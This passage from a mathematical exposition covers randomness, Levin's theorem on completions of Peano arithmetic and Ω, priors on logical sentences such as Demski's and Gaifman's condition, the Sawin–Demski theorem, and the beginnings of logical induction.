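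The sets $V_k$ are not quite a Martin-Löf test, because a program can't list them without mistakes. It can detect when $F$ has printed $f(k)$ bits, but a value of $u$ that appears later may show that some of those bits are wrong. The program then has to withdraw toss sequences it has already listed. Johanna Franklin and Keng Meng Ng proved that a random sequence passes all tests with such withdrawals exactly when it does not compute the halting problem. $X$ fails one of these tests, so it computes the halting problem.

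In the other direction, every completion computes some random sequence. *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* (2022) proves that if a completion computes a random sequence $x$ that does not compute the completion, it also computes a second random sequence $y$ such that $x$ and $y$ together compute the completion. Some completions do not compute the halting problem. For these, Stephan's theorem implies that neither $x$ nor $y$ alone can compute any completion. Since the two together can, the theorem also implies that the sequence made by alternating their bits is not random.

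### What every completion shares with Ω

Stephan's theorem covers random sources. To say something about arbitrary methods, including mathematical insight, Levin looked for a property that all completions have and that is hard to acquire by any means. He used Andrei Kolmogorov's measure of the information that two strings have in common:

$$I(x:y)=K(x)+K(y)-K(x,y).$$

Here $K(x,y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings, and all programs mark their own end. If $x$ records 1,000 coin tosses and $y$ is the same record backwards, then $x$, $y$ and the pair each have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so $x$ and $y$ share about 1,000 bits. Two separate records of 1,000 tosses share almost no information.

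In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) prove two conservation laws that Levin discovered. If a program of $\ell$ bits turns $x$ into $z$, then $z$ has at most $\ell$ bits more information about $y$ than $x$ had, plus a constant. If the program also uses coin tosses, the probability of gaining a further $d$ bits is at most a constant times $2^{-d}$. A 10,000-bit program can contribute 10,000 bits about a chosen target, because someone may have written them into it, but the chance that coin tosses add another 100 is at most about $2^{-100}$.

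For infinite sequences, Levin takes an average over the finite strings that programs can produce from them:

$$2^{I(X:Y)}=\sum_{x,y}m(x\mid X)\,m(y\mid Y)\,2^{I(x:y)}.$$

The factor $m(x\mid X)$ is the probability that a universal coin-tossing program with access to $X$ prints $x$ and halts. The sum is infinite if the number of bits shared by prefixes of $X$ and $Y$ grows fast enough.

**Levin's theorem.** Every completion of PA has infinite mutual information with Ω.

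Bienvenu and Porter extended the theorem to the members of every deep set. To prove it for total extensions of $u$, we use depth to choose $f(n)$ so that the strings in $C_{f(n)}$ have total probability at most $2^{-n}$ under the universal prior for finite strings, which gives each string $x$ probability $2^{-K(x)}$ up to a constant factor. Given the list $C_{f(n)}$, we can multiply the probability of every string on it by $2^n$ and give all other strings probability zero. The new probabilities add up to at most 1, so they form a valid prior. Multiplying a string's probability by $2^n$ shortens its description by $n$ bits, so the list contains about $n$ bits of information about each string on it.

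Slightly more than $n$ digits of Ω are enough to calculate the list, because they determine which of the first $f(n)$ values of $u$ exist. Those digits therefore share at least $n$ bits with the length-$f(n)$ prefix of every total extension, up to a term that grows like $\log n$.

Since $f(n)$ is about $2^n$, the first $N$ values of an extension must contain at least about $\log_2 N$ bits of information about Ω. Levin shows that this bound can be improved by at most a constant factor. For any sequence, every nonempty effectively closed set has a member whose first $N$ bits share at most $5\log_2 N$ bits of information with that sequence, plus a constant. For a million values, the smallest possible amount of information about Ω is therefore between about 20 and 100 bits, ignoring constants and smaller terms. The logarithmic bound also explains the rate of $1/n$, because the probability of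 getting $\log_2 n$ bits about Ω by chance is about $2^{-\log_2 n} = 1/n$.

### Why the shared information does not reveal Ω

Andrei Muchnik observed that if every total extension of $u$ computes a certain sequence, that sequence is computable. This seems to conflict with Levin's theorem, because Ω is uncomputable and so some total extension does not compute it. Laurent Bienvenu noted a sharper conflict. Ω is still random for someone who can consult a certain completion $T$, so $T$ does not help shorten the description of Ω's digits. Bienvenu and colleagues use the same fact for every random sequence that computes the halting problem.

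The explanation lies in the definition of mutual information. The formula for $I(x:y)$ is equivalent, up to a constant, to the number of bits that we save in describing $x$ if we know both $y$ and its complexity $K(y)$. Knowing $y$ alone may save much less. Let $y$ be the prefix of length $f(n)$ of a total extension that doesn't help to compress Ω. Bienvenu and Porter calculate how many bits we still need for the first $n$ digits of Ω:

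| What we already know | Bits needed for $n$ digits of Ω, up to terms of order $\log n$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $n$ |
| $y$ | $n$ |
| $y$ and the number $K(y)$ | 0 |

Since $K$ is uncomputable, we cannot in general compute $K(y)$ from $y$. If we know both, we can run all programs of length $K(y)$ until one prints $y$, and that program is a shortest program for $y$.

For an extension of this kind, the key must contain nearly $n$ bits of information, so it is a number no smaller than $2^n$ divided by some power of $n$. For a random sequence, the complexity of a prefix is close to its length, so the key adds little new information. Levin points out that this fits Stephan's theorem, which says that random sequences able to compute a completion can also compute the halting problem.

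### The Independence Postulate

Levin's theorem states what a completion contains. To conclude that nobody can obtain one, he adds an assumption about the physical world.

Under the Independence Postulate, if an $n$-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence $X$, and $k$ bits of instructions are enough to locate a sequence $Y$ in the physical world, then $I(X:Y)<n+k+c$ for a small constant $c$.

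The instructions work like an address, and Levin gives an internet address as an example. The address's length has to count, because otherwise the postulate would be false. A computer that prints every string of 1,000 bits also prints the first 1,000 digits of Ω, but directions to the right place in its output are about 1,000 bits long.

Ω has a short definition, so if a completion existed in the physical world at an address of finite length, the postulate would require its mutual information with Ω to be finite, which would contradict Levin's theorem. The postulate therefore implies that no physical process, whether it uses computation, chance or human thought, yields true arithmetic or any other completion of PA.

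Epstein (2022), in *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate*, applies the postulate to the sequence that records which programs halt. The first $2^n$ bits of this sequence have complexity at least about $n$, but a fixed statement plus a description of $n$ defines them. Their address must therefore have at least $n-K(n)-c$ bits, for some constant $c$. For $n=1000$, the doubled code describes $n$ in 22 bits, so the address has at least $978-c$ bits.

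The observable universe has far too few atoms to store a table of $2^{1000}$ answers. A table of $10^{18}$ answers could exist, but the first $10^{18}$ values of a total extension have to contain only about 60 bits of information about Ω, and the unknown constants could easily be larger than that. So the postulate does not rule out any table of answers that people could write down.

Levin also proves a version for theories that leave some questions open. For each $n$, such a theory either fails to decide a particular $n$-bit input of $u$ or contains nearly $n$ bits about Ω. This version restricts Gödel's claim that insight can eventually settle every question, because a method that left no input undecided would have to supply more and more information about Ω. It also does not restrict the answers of a mathematician who has correctly answered a thousand questions, because that mathematician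 has still left most inputs undecided.

Levin compares the postulate with the Church–Turing thesis, under which programs can compute whatever a definite procedure can. Every finite string is computable, so that thesis does not restrict finite records. It also rules out only the production of an uncomputable target itself, whereas the postulate rules out anything that contains much information about the target. Levin needed this stronger form to draw a conclusion about completions, because there is no single uncomputable sequence that all of them compute.

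The main support for the postulate comes from the conservation laws, which are theorems covering computation, coin tosses and any combination of the two. Levin argues from them by induction. We explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, and the simple ones known to us are deterministic or random. If a complicated process produced unlimited information about Ω, some elementary process within it would have to as well, and no further reduction could explain that elementary process. Quantum mechanics does not obviously provide such a process. Its amplitudes behave differently from probabilities, but Levin does not expect them, or any later addition to physics, to leak information about a mathematical target.

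The laws do not show that nature contains only processes of these kinds. They limit only what later processing can add, so they do not explain where the information in the first strings came from. Levin accepts that nobody can rule out an elementary source of information about Ω. He compares the postulate with the principle that one cannot extract power from uniform heat, which also cannot be proved but has proven arguments in its favour. The notion of locating a sequence in the physical world is also informal. Bienvenu and Porter remark that Levin does not fully specify it, and they leave the validity of the postulate to philosophical discussion.

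Gödel would have rejected the premise that thought consists only of mechanical and random steps, so the conservation laws alone do not refute him. But Levin's theorem does not depend on that premise. It implies that if insight could settle every question of arithmetic consistently, even with some false answers, it would have to supply unlimited information about the digits of Ω. Gödel did not explain how reflecting on the meaning of mathematical concepts could do that.

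## 1964–2014: Probabilities on sentences instead of bits

Every prior that a program can approximate from below gives the completions of PA zero total weight, but a limit-computable prior can put all its weight on a single completion. That prior gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, even those that PA leaves open. To keep every open sentence in play, we can spread the weight over many completions:

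1. List the sentences that are consistent with PA as $\chi_1,\chi_2,\chi_3,\dots$ The halting oracle determines which sentences belong on the list.
2. For each $\chi_i$, run the accept-if-consistent procedure with $\chi_i$ added to PA. The result is a completion $T_i$ that contains $\chi_i$.
3. Give $T_i$ the weight $1/(i(i+1))$. The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.

The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions on the list that contain it. The first 999 completions determine this probability to within 1/1000, and using more completions gives any accuracy we want, so the prior is limit-computable. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) uses the same weights to prove that there is a prior that gives positive probability to every satisfiable sentence of a richer logic.

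### Coherence

It is often easier to describe such a prior by the probabilities of sentences than by the probabilities of bit strings. A function $P$ from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent over PA if it meets two conditions:

- $P(s)=1$ for every theorem $s$ of PA.
- $P(s\text{ or }t)=P(s)+P(t)$ whenever PA proves that $s$ and $t$ are not both true.

The other familiar rules follow. For example, PA proves "$s$ or not $s$", and $s$ and its negation are never both true, so their probabilities add up to 1. If PA proves that $s$ implies $t$, then $P(s)\le P(t)$, so sentences that PA proves equivalent have equal probabilities.

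Coherent probabilities correspond exactly to measures that put all their weight on completions. A coherent $P$ determines the probability of the string 010, which is the probability that sentence 1 is true and sentences 0 and 2 are false. Conversely, a measure on completions determines $P(s)$, which is the total weight of the completions that contain $s$. Gaifman and Snir (1982) describe the same correspondence using models of the language, which they call worlds.

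The second condition covers only two sentences at a time, but a measure must also be additive over infinitely many cases. Hutter and colleagues show that this requires no further condition. If infinitely many sentences cannot all be true together, some finite set of them is already contradictory, so no probability is lost in going from finitely many cases to infinitely many.

A coherent $P$ assigns probability 1 to the set of completions, so by the Jockusch–Soare theorem no program can approximate $P$ from below. At best, then, $P$ is limit-computable.

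### Gaifman's condition

Coherence says little about the relation between a universal claim and its instances. Haim Gaifman, whose paper *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) began this line of work, proposed that the probability of a universal claim should be the limit of the probabilities of its finite conjunctions:

$$P(\forall n\,\varphi(n))=\lim_{n\to\infty}P(\varphi(0)\wedge\varphi(1)\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi(n)).$$

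The left side cannot exceed the right, because the universal claim implies every conjunction. But the left side can be smaller. For example, let $\varphi(n)$ be "$n$ is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in PA". PA proves each instance by checking $n$, so every conjunction has probability 1. The universal claim is "PA is consistent", which PA does not prove. The prior built from the list $\chi_1,\chi_2,\dots$ gives positive probability to "PA is inconsistent", so it fails Gaifman's condition.

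For the language of arithmetic, only one coherent prior satisfies the condition. For each formula $\varphi(x)$, the condition requires probability zero for the completions that contain every instance of $\varphi$ but also contain $\neg\forall x\,\varphi(x)$. There are only countably many formulas, so a completion is ω-consistent with probability 1. True arithmetic is the only ω-consistent completion, so it gets all the probability. No arithmetically definable prior gives true arithmetic positive probability, so this prior is not computable even with a halting oracle of any finite level.

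If we add a new predicate to the language, such as $B(n)$ for "raven $n$ is black", many priors meet the condition, because the axioms of arithmetic do not determine which ravens are black. These priors differ only in the probabilities they give to sentences about ravens.

### When evidence confirms a universal claim

Hutter and colleagues want a prior that can learn universal claims from their instances. Since $\forall n\,\varphi(n)$ implies its instances,

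$$P(\forall n\,\varphi(n)\mid\varphi(0)\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi(n))=\frac{P(\forall n\,\varphi(n))}{P(\varphi(0)\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi(n))}.$$

This ratio tends to 1 exactly when the universal claim has positive probability and the denominator, the probability of the conjunction of instances, falls to that same value. If the claim has probability 0.1 and the conjunctions' probabilities level off at 0.4, no number of instances can raise the claim's probability above 1/4.

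If a prior treats the colour of each raven as a fair coin toss, the next raven is black with probability 1/2, however many black ravens we have seen. The claim that all ravens are black has probability zero, and we remain certain that a raven of another colour exists. If we instead give the claim a prior probability of 1 per cent and the coin-toss model the other 99, the claim's probability rises to about 91 per cent after 10 black ravens and about 99.99 per cent after 20. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior has to assign probabilities to quantified sentences directly, even if we only want to predict the next raven.

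They call the second requirement the Cournot condition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that events of probability zero do not happen. The condition requires a sentence to have positive probability if it is true in some model where every exception to a universal claim has a name. For the natural numbers, the names are the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on. Their main theorem on learning is that a prior can confirm every universal claim that is true in such a model exactly when it meets both Gaifman's condition and the Cournot condition.

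A prior can satisfy Gaifman's condition and give positive probability to every sentence that has a suitable model. We can construct one by listing these sentences, choosing a suitable model for each, and giving the models the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. However, no prior can satisfy the condition and also give positive probability to every consistent sentence. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA, but any model of both contains a "proof" of a contradiction whose code is larger than every numeral.

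Hutter and colleagues also describe a procedure that assigns probabilities to sentences one at a time, splitting the probability of each branch between the next sentence and its negation. They note that this is not an algorithm, because no program can decide which branches are satisfiable. For arithmetic, Gaifman's condition also puts the prior far beyond what a program with a halting oracle could compute.

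### Demski's random theories

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) gives two reasons why conditioning $M$ on the axioms fails as a more direct way to get a prior on sentences. The first is that $M$ is defined without regard to what the bits mean, so after we condition on a 1 for sentence $A$, it still gives some probability to a 1 for the negation of $A$.

The second reason is that the programs in $M$ print bits in order, whereas a search finds theorems in an order unrelated to their Gödel numbers. Demski considers priors built from programs that print pairs of a position and a bit, in any order. Such a program can print 1 for each theorem of PA and 0 for each sentence that PA refutes, and leave the other positions blank, so PA as a partial theory gets positive weight. But if a program fills every position and never changes a bit, another program can print the same bits in order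 by waiting for each one, so the completions of PA still get no weight.

If programs may also change bits they have already written, and only the last value at each position counts, the limit-computable completions get positive weight too. But Demski, citing Schmidhuber, notes that no program can approximate the resulting prior.

His own proposal builds the logic into the process. Starting from PA, it runs as follows:

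1. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with PA and all the sentences kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

$P(s)$ is the probability that the process ever keeps $s$. With probability 1, it keeps exactly one of $s$ and its negation. Each draw has the same positive chance of producing $s$, so if $s$ remains consistent with the kept sentences, the process eventually draws and keeps it. If $s$ becomes inconsistent with them, its negation follows from them, and the process eventually draws and keeps the negation. The kept sentences therefore form a completion, and $P$ is coherent. Demski's original version starts from pure logic with no axioms, and the same argument works.

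The process needs a halting oracle for step 2, but we can approximate $P(s)$ by repeated trials. In trial $t$, Demski's program spends $t$ steps looking for a contradiction after each draw, and drops the newest sentence if it finds one. The trial ends when the program keeps $s$ or its negation. Some trials use inconsistent sets of sentences, but these become rare as $t$ grows. The share of trials that end with $s$ therefore tends to $P(s)$, though we never know how close the current share is.

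### A sentence of 20 bits

Jeremy Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, gives a simple lower bound for this prior. He wrote the note at a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, held in December 2013. Suppose we write sentences in a code that marks its own end, and draw a sentence of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. If $s$ is consistent with PA and has 20 bits, the first draw is $s$ with probability

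$$2^{-20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

The process keeps $s$ in that case, so $P(s)$ is at least about one in a million. If $s$ is also unprovable and its negation takes 3 more bits, the negation has probability at least $2^{-23}$, so $P(s)$ is at most $1-2^{-23}$. These bounds depend only on the sentence's length and consistency, not on how hard it is.

The bound does not directly help with infinitely many axioms. Suppose we ask how likely the process is to reach PA from pure logic. No finite set of sentences in the language of arithmetic is consistent with PA and implies all its induction axioms. So after any finite number of draws consistent with PA, some induction axiom is still undecided, and the next draw may contradict it.

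There are two ways to give the whole induction scheme positive probability. One is to use extra vocabulary, which Demski's language contains. With variables for sets of numbers, a single axiom can state induction for every set, and finitely many further axioms can guarantee that each formula of arithmetic defines a set. ACA₀, a well-known fragment of second-order arithmetic, does this. The conjunction of its axioms is a single sentence that implies every induction axiom of PA, so a process that draws this sentence first also yields all of those axioms.

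The other way is to draw whole theories. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a version that Benja Fallenstein and Demski helped develop. It feeds coin tosses to a universal machine, reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences, and keeps the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept before. If a 500-bit program lists the axioms of PA, the first list contains exactly those axioms with probability at least $2^{-500}$. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version still lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's method on empirical data, but gives only a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap.

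### Statistics and limited reasoners

Hahn's note also contains an objection to Demski's prior by Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley. If we condition on exactly 90 of 100 logically unrelated basic statements $\varphi(1),\dots,\varphi(100)$ being true, each should have a probability of about 90 per cent. But Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each statement in turn until 10 have come out false. This takes about 20 statements, and the remaining 80 or so must then be true.

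Hahn's example has $10^{100}$ statements, of which 90 per cent are true. The process tends to reach the shortest statements first, so short statements get a probability close to one half and long ones close to 1. Any number below $10^{100}$ with a short description then counts as a likely exception to the trend, even if it has nothing else to do with the statements. If the process reached the statements in a random order, the average would be right.

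The participants at the workshop wanted a prior with four properties:

- A program can compute it and quickly update it on new axioms.
- As the reasoner considers more sentences, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order of the sentences.
- A sentence of $\ell$ bits gets at least $2^{-\ell}$ unless coherence forces it to zero.
- Single cases follow known statistics.

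Hahn finds that Demski's prior has the second and third properties, lacks the fourth, and seems hard to compute quickly. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent prior that maximises a weighted form of entropy, a measure of how evenly a prior spreads its probability. Another idea was to condition on a different statement, that a $\varphi(i)$ drawn at random, with short ones favoured, is true with probability 90 per cent. The language would need new symbols to describe this draw. None of these ideas was a finished proposal.

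The reasoner in Hahn's note considers only a finite list of sentences, which makes the first property achievable. Coherence then requires two sentences to have the same probability only if a proof of their equivalence uses only sentences on the list. This leaves finitely many equations in finitely many unknowns, which a program can solve. The reasoner may be unsure of a theorem whose proof needs sentences outside the list. This does not contradict the result that no coherent prior is computable, because that result concerns coherence over all sentences at once.

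Christiano developed this approach in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. According to MIRI's *New report* (June 2014), he proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations. The algorithm relaxes logical consistency to suit a reasoner with limited time, but still allows useful inferences. He also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations. For example, if a theory predicts what a calculator will display, the display is evidence about the theory. Christiano's method is practical to compute, unlike Demski's prior, but it gives up that prior's full coherence.

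### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Demski concedes that in his prior, the probability of a universal claim need not tend to 1 as we observe more instances. "PA is consistent" is an example when the process starts from PA. PA already proves every instance, so checking them doesn't change the probability. If "PA is inconsistent" is $\ell$ bits long, the probability that PA is consistent stays at or below $1-2^{-\ell}$.

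In July 2013 Demski and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that repairing this has a drawback. Their theorem concerns Π₁ and Π₂ sentences. A Π₁ sentence has the form "for all $n$, $\varphi(n)$", where a program can check each instance, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for all $m$ there is an $n$ such that $\varphi(m,n)$", such as "for every $m$ there is a pair of twin primes above $m$". A single counterexample refutes a false Π₁ sentence, but finite checks may never settle a Π₂ sentence.

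MIRI's *New report* (December 2014) summarises the result. If a computable method comes to believe every true Π₁ sentence and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give some short true Π₂ sentences "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities". A self-referential sentence proves a precise version from three assumptions:

- For every sentence $s$ and stage $t$, a program computes an estimate $P_t(s)$, which is a fraction.
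- If $s$ is a true Π₁ sentence, its estimates tend to 1 as $t$ grows.
- If the estimates for $s$ tend to 1 and PA proves that $s$ and $r$ are not both true, the estimates for $r$ tend to 0.

**Then there is a true Π₂ sentence whose estimates fall below every positive level at arbitrarily late stages.** By the same fixed-point method as in Tarski's theorem, there is a sentence $D$ that PA proves equivalent to

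$$\text{for every } n \text{ there is a stage } t\ge n \text{ with } P_t(D)<2^{-n}.$$

1. Suppose $D$ is false. Then for some number $k$, the estimates for $D$ are at least $2^{-k}$ at every stage from $k$ onwards.
2. The sentence that states this is a true Π₁ sentence, because a program can check each stage. Its estimates therefore tend to 1.
3. PA proves that this sentence contradicts $D$, so the estimates for $D$ tend to 0. They must then fall below $2^{-k}$ at some late stage, which contradicts step 1.
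4. So $D$ is true, and its estimates come as close to 0 as we like, however late we look.

If the estimates for $D$ converge, their limit is zero. $D$ is also short when the method is simple, because it consists of the program for the estimates plus a fixed amount of text. Changing the method to give $D$ a higher probability does not help, because the new method has its own version of $D$.

The assumptions do not require the estimates to converge for every sentence, but if they converge to a coherent prior $P$, the second assumption cannot hold. To see why, suppose that $P$ is coherent and limit-computable and gives every true Π₁ sentence probability 1. With a halting oracle we can compute $P$ and build a completion $T$, adding each sentence or its negation so that the joint probability of the choices stays positive. $T$ then contains every true Π₁ sentence, including "program $p$ never halts"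 for each program that runs forever. Whenever a program halts, PA proves that it does, so $T$ gives the correct result for every finite computation that uses the halting oracle.

We can therefore use $T$ to compute a total extension of the universal partial predicate for programs with the halting oracle. Since the halting oracle computes $T$, it also computes this extension. This is a contradiction, because the diagonal argument for $u$ also works for these programs and shows that the halting oracle cannot compute such an extension.

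Every coherent, limit-computable prior gives some true Π₁ sentence a probability below 1, so better design cannot remove this defect from Demski's prior. The same result applies to the final beliefs of logical inductors, introduced in 2016.

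## 2016–2018: Logical induction, and conditioning the universal prior on theorems

Demski's prior has the rules of logic built in. Another method starts from $M$, which contains no logic, and supplies the logic as data. We let bit $n$ stand for sentence $n$ and search through the proofs of PA in order of length. When we find a proof of sentence $n$, we condition $M$ on bit $n$ being 1, and when we find a disproof, we condition on bit $n$ being 0. The pseudonymous writer cousin_it (2018) proposed this on the forum LessWrong in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* and retracted the post after readers objected.

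### Ratios of vanishing probabilities

The search does not find theorems in numerical order, so we need probabilities for scattered bits. Let $F_k$ be the first $k$ facts that the search finds, such as "bit 7 is 1". Let $M(F_k)$ be the probability that the universal machine prints enough bits to cover all these positions, with the correct value at each. The probability of sentence $s$ after $k$ facts is then

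$$M(s\mid F_k)=\frac{M(F_k\text{ and bit }s\text{ is }1)}{M(F_k)}.$$

Every provable sentence gets probability 1 by the time the search proves it. The method is useful only if the probabilities are good before then.

If $M(F_k)$ fell to a limit $w>0$, the numerator would also fall to a limit, so the probability of every sentence would converge. The total log loss on all the facts would be at most $\log_2(1/w)$, so $M$ could give a newly proved theorem a low probability only finitely many times.

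But a sequence that satisfies all the facts has a 1 for every theorem of PA and a 0 for every refutable sentence, and the set of such sequences is negligible. So $M(F_k)$ tends to zero, and the total loss grows without bound. For a sentence that PA leaves open, the numerator and the denominator both tend to zero, and their ratio need not converge. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give this as the reason we cannot get approximately coherent beliefs by conditioning $M$ on more axioms of PA each day. The argument removes the usual reason for expecting the ratios to converge, but it doesn't prove that they fail to.

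In the original post, cousin_it expected the probabilities to converge extremely fast, because $M$ would pick up every computable regularity among the theorems. This relied on the idea that a true hypothesis with positive prior probability always ends up with a probability near 1. A counterexample in the comments, also by cousin_it, shows that this is false for priors in general. Take two hypotheses with prior probability 1/2 each:

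- All even-numbered bits are 0, and the odd-numbered bits are coin tosses.
- All odd-numbered bits are 0, and the even-numbered bits are coin tosses.

If the observed bits are 0000…, each hypothesis's weight halves, before normalization, at every bit it treats as a coin toss. The probability of the first hypothesis therefore alternates forever between 1/2 and 1/3, even though every even-numbered bit is 0. The mixture's probability that the next bit is 0 alternates between 3/4 and 2/3.

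A standard theorem of probability guarantees that the probability of a true hypothesis tends to 1, except in cases with total probability zero. The sequence 0000… has weight zero under this mixture, so it can be an exception. $M$ gives 0000… positive weight because the sequence is computable. But for the theorems of PA, the sequences that fit the facts all belong to a set of weight zero under $M$, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of them.

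### What M can learn about part of a sequence

Vanessa Kosoy asked which results supported the claim that $M$ picks up all computable regularities. The closest one she knew of was in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which covers sequences in which only some bits follow a rule. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary.

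Their theorem uses a program $f$ that reads the bits so far and returns 0, 1 or "no prediction". If $f$ makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and they are all correct, then the probability that $M_{\text{norm}}$ gives to the predicted bits tends to 1. The proof compares $M$ with $m$, where $m(x)$ is the probability that a universal coin-tossing program prints exactly $x$ and halts:

1. Let $x$ be a prefix that ends with a correctly predicted bit, and let $y$ be the same string with its last bit changed. A program that prints $y$ has just contradicted $f$.
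2. We can modify every program to halt at its first contradiction with $f$. So $M(y)$ is at most a constant times $m(y)$.
3. Changing the last bit of a string changes $m$ by at most a constant factor. So the probability that $M_{\text{norm}}$ gives to the wrong bit is at most a constant times $m(x)/M(x)$.
4. Along every infinite sequence, $m(x)/M(x)$ tends to zero.

Step 4 is a result that Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Keng Meng Ng and Dan Turetsky communicated privately in 2010.

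Normalisation matters here, because Lattimore and colleagues also proved that $M$ itself fails to learn the repeated bits, a theorem that Leike and Hutter later used. For each number $n$, they build a string $z$ after which $M$ gives nearly all its probability to the output ending. They start with the empty string and, whenever the estimate of $M(z0)$ or $M(z1)$ passes $2^{-n}$, extend $z$ by the other bit. This happens at most $2^n$ times, because each extension rules out a continuation with probability at least $2^{-n}$. When it stops, the two continuations of $z$ have total probability at most $2^{1-n}$. But a program can print $z$ given $n$, so $M(z)$ is at least a constant times $1/n^2$. $M_{\text{norm}}$ avoids the problem because its prediction depends only on the relative probabilities of the two continuations.

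Kosoy pointed out that the theorem does not cover relations between future bits. Suppose a computable rule makes bits $i$ and $j$ equal. The theorem implies that $M_{\text{norm}}$ will predict the later bit well after seeing every bit before it. As far as she knew, nobody had proved that the two bits get the same probability in advance. This is a serious gap for logic, because we want to know that two unproved sentences are equivalent, or that one implies the other, before we can settle either.

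Lattimore and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover the rule "every theorem of PA has a 1". A program that predicts 1 when it finds a proof never halts on an unprovable sentence, so it never returns "no prediction". Their theorem still holds for programs that fail to halt on some strings, provided they halt on every prefix of the observed sequence. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that it fails without this restriction.

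They also left open how fast $M_{\text{norm}}$ learns, and hoped that the total error on the predicted bits might be bounded by the complexity of $f$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that this is false. For some computable pattern, there are arbitrarily long strings on which the errors add up to at least a constant times $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$, where $N$ is the length of the string. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, however, because fewer than $i(i+1)2^i$ errors are larger than $2^{-i}$, up to a constant factor that depends on the pattern. Errors of about that size therefore contribute at most about $i(i+1)/2^i$ to the sum of squares, and these contributions have a finite total over all $i$.

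If the sum of the squared errors is finite, the errors converge to zero. This matters because Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public proof of the result in step 4. Their own proof does not need that result, at least when $f$ halts on every string.

Their bound on the squares is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern. They get a polynomial bound when the sequence alternates between arbitrary inputs and the labels that a fixed program gives them, provided the program runs within a computable time limit. For example, the inputs could be sentences of Presburger arithmetic in any order, and the labels their truth values. No program can supply the truth values of all sentences of PA.

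### Programs that fit every theorem found so far

Wei Dai raised a different objection, about which programs survive the conditioning. A program could search all proofs of up to $10^{100}$ symbols, then print 1 for each sentence it has proved, 0 for each it has refuted, and a random bit for every other sentence. This program is short, because $10^{100}$ has a short description, and it agrees with every fact we could ever find in practice.

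Dai could not think of comparably short programs that would do as well, apart from versions with other cutoffs. A program that also guesses well about sentences with longer proofs needs extra instructions, which don't improve its predictions of the facts below the cutoff. So nearly all the probability should go to programs that toss coins for exactly the sentences we wanted to know about. If the search passed $10^{100}$ symbols, the probability would shift to programs with higher cutoffs, but no finite cutoff covers all theorems.

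cousin_it suggested using a prior that favours fast programs. One such prior, the speed prior, scores a program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Charlie Steiner replied that rewarding only speed favours a table of stored answers. For $N$ sentences, a table is about $N$ bits long and takes about $N$ steps to print, whereas a search program has a length of about $\log N$ but a running time that grows faster than any computable function. A useful prior would have to favour something between the two, and nobody in the discussion found a principled way to set the balance.

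Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, attributed the problem to Bayesian mixtures themselves. Suppose that every even-numbered bit is 1 and that the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. We mix two hypotheses. The first predicts every even-numbered bit correctly and treats the others as coin tosses. The second predicts every odd-numbered bit correctly, but gives 0 a probability of 90 per cent at every fourth even-numbered position.

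In each run of eight bits, the second hypothesis gains a factor of 16 over the first on the four odd-numbered bits and loses a factor of 10 on its one bad prediction, for a net gain of a factor of 1.6. After 20 runs it is ahead by a factor of about 12,000. The mixture therefore follows the second hypothesis more and more closely, and keeps assigning a probability of about 10 per cent to the correct value of a bit that is always 1.

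A mixture of all computable measures is safe from any such hypothesis that is computable. We can correct the hypothesis to predict 1 at every even-numbered position, and the corrected version is also in the mixture. Garrabrant noted that this protection comes from the range of hypotheses, not from the way the mixture combines them. Adding one uncomputable hypothesis can remove the protection. cousin_it replied that this was an objection to Bayesian reasoning in general. Garrabrant agreed, but only for cases in which the prior gives the real world probability zero. A prior built from programs gives probability zero to the complete set of arithmetic truths.

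### Prices and traders

Logical induction replaces the mixture with a market in which each sentence has shares. A share is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Its price, between 0 and 1 dollar, serves as the sentence's probability and may change every day.

A slow proof search runs alongside the market. For example, by day $n$ it might have found all theorems of PA with proofs of at most $n$ characters. An assignment of truth values to all sentences is plausible on day $n$ if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem found so far true. As the search continues, fewer assignments remain plausible.

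A trader is a program that issues an order each day to buy some shares and sell others at that day's prices. It must write the order for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. A trader exploits the market if the total value of its cash and shares, over all days and all plausible assignments, is bounded below but not above. A computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

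Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which PA proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but proves neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$, so the search never settles either sentence. A trader buys 10 shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and 10 shares of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once the search proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every plausible assignment. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this forever, so a logical inductor has to correct them.

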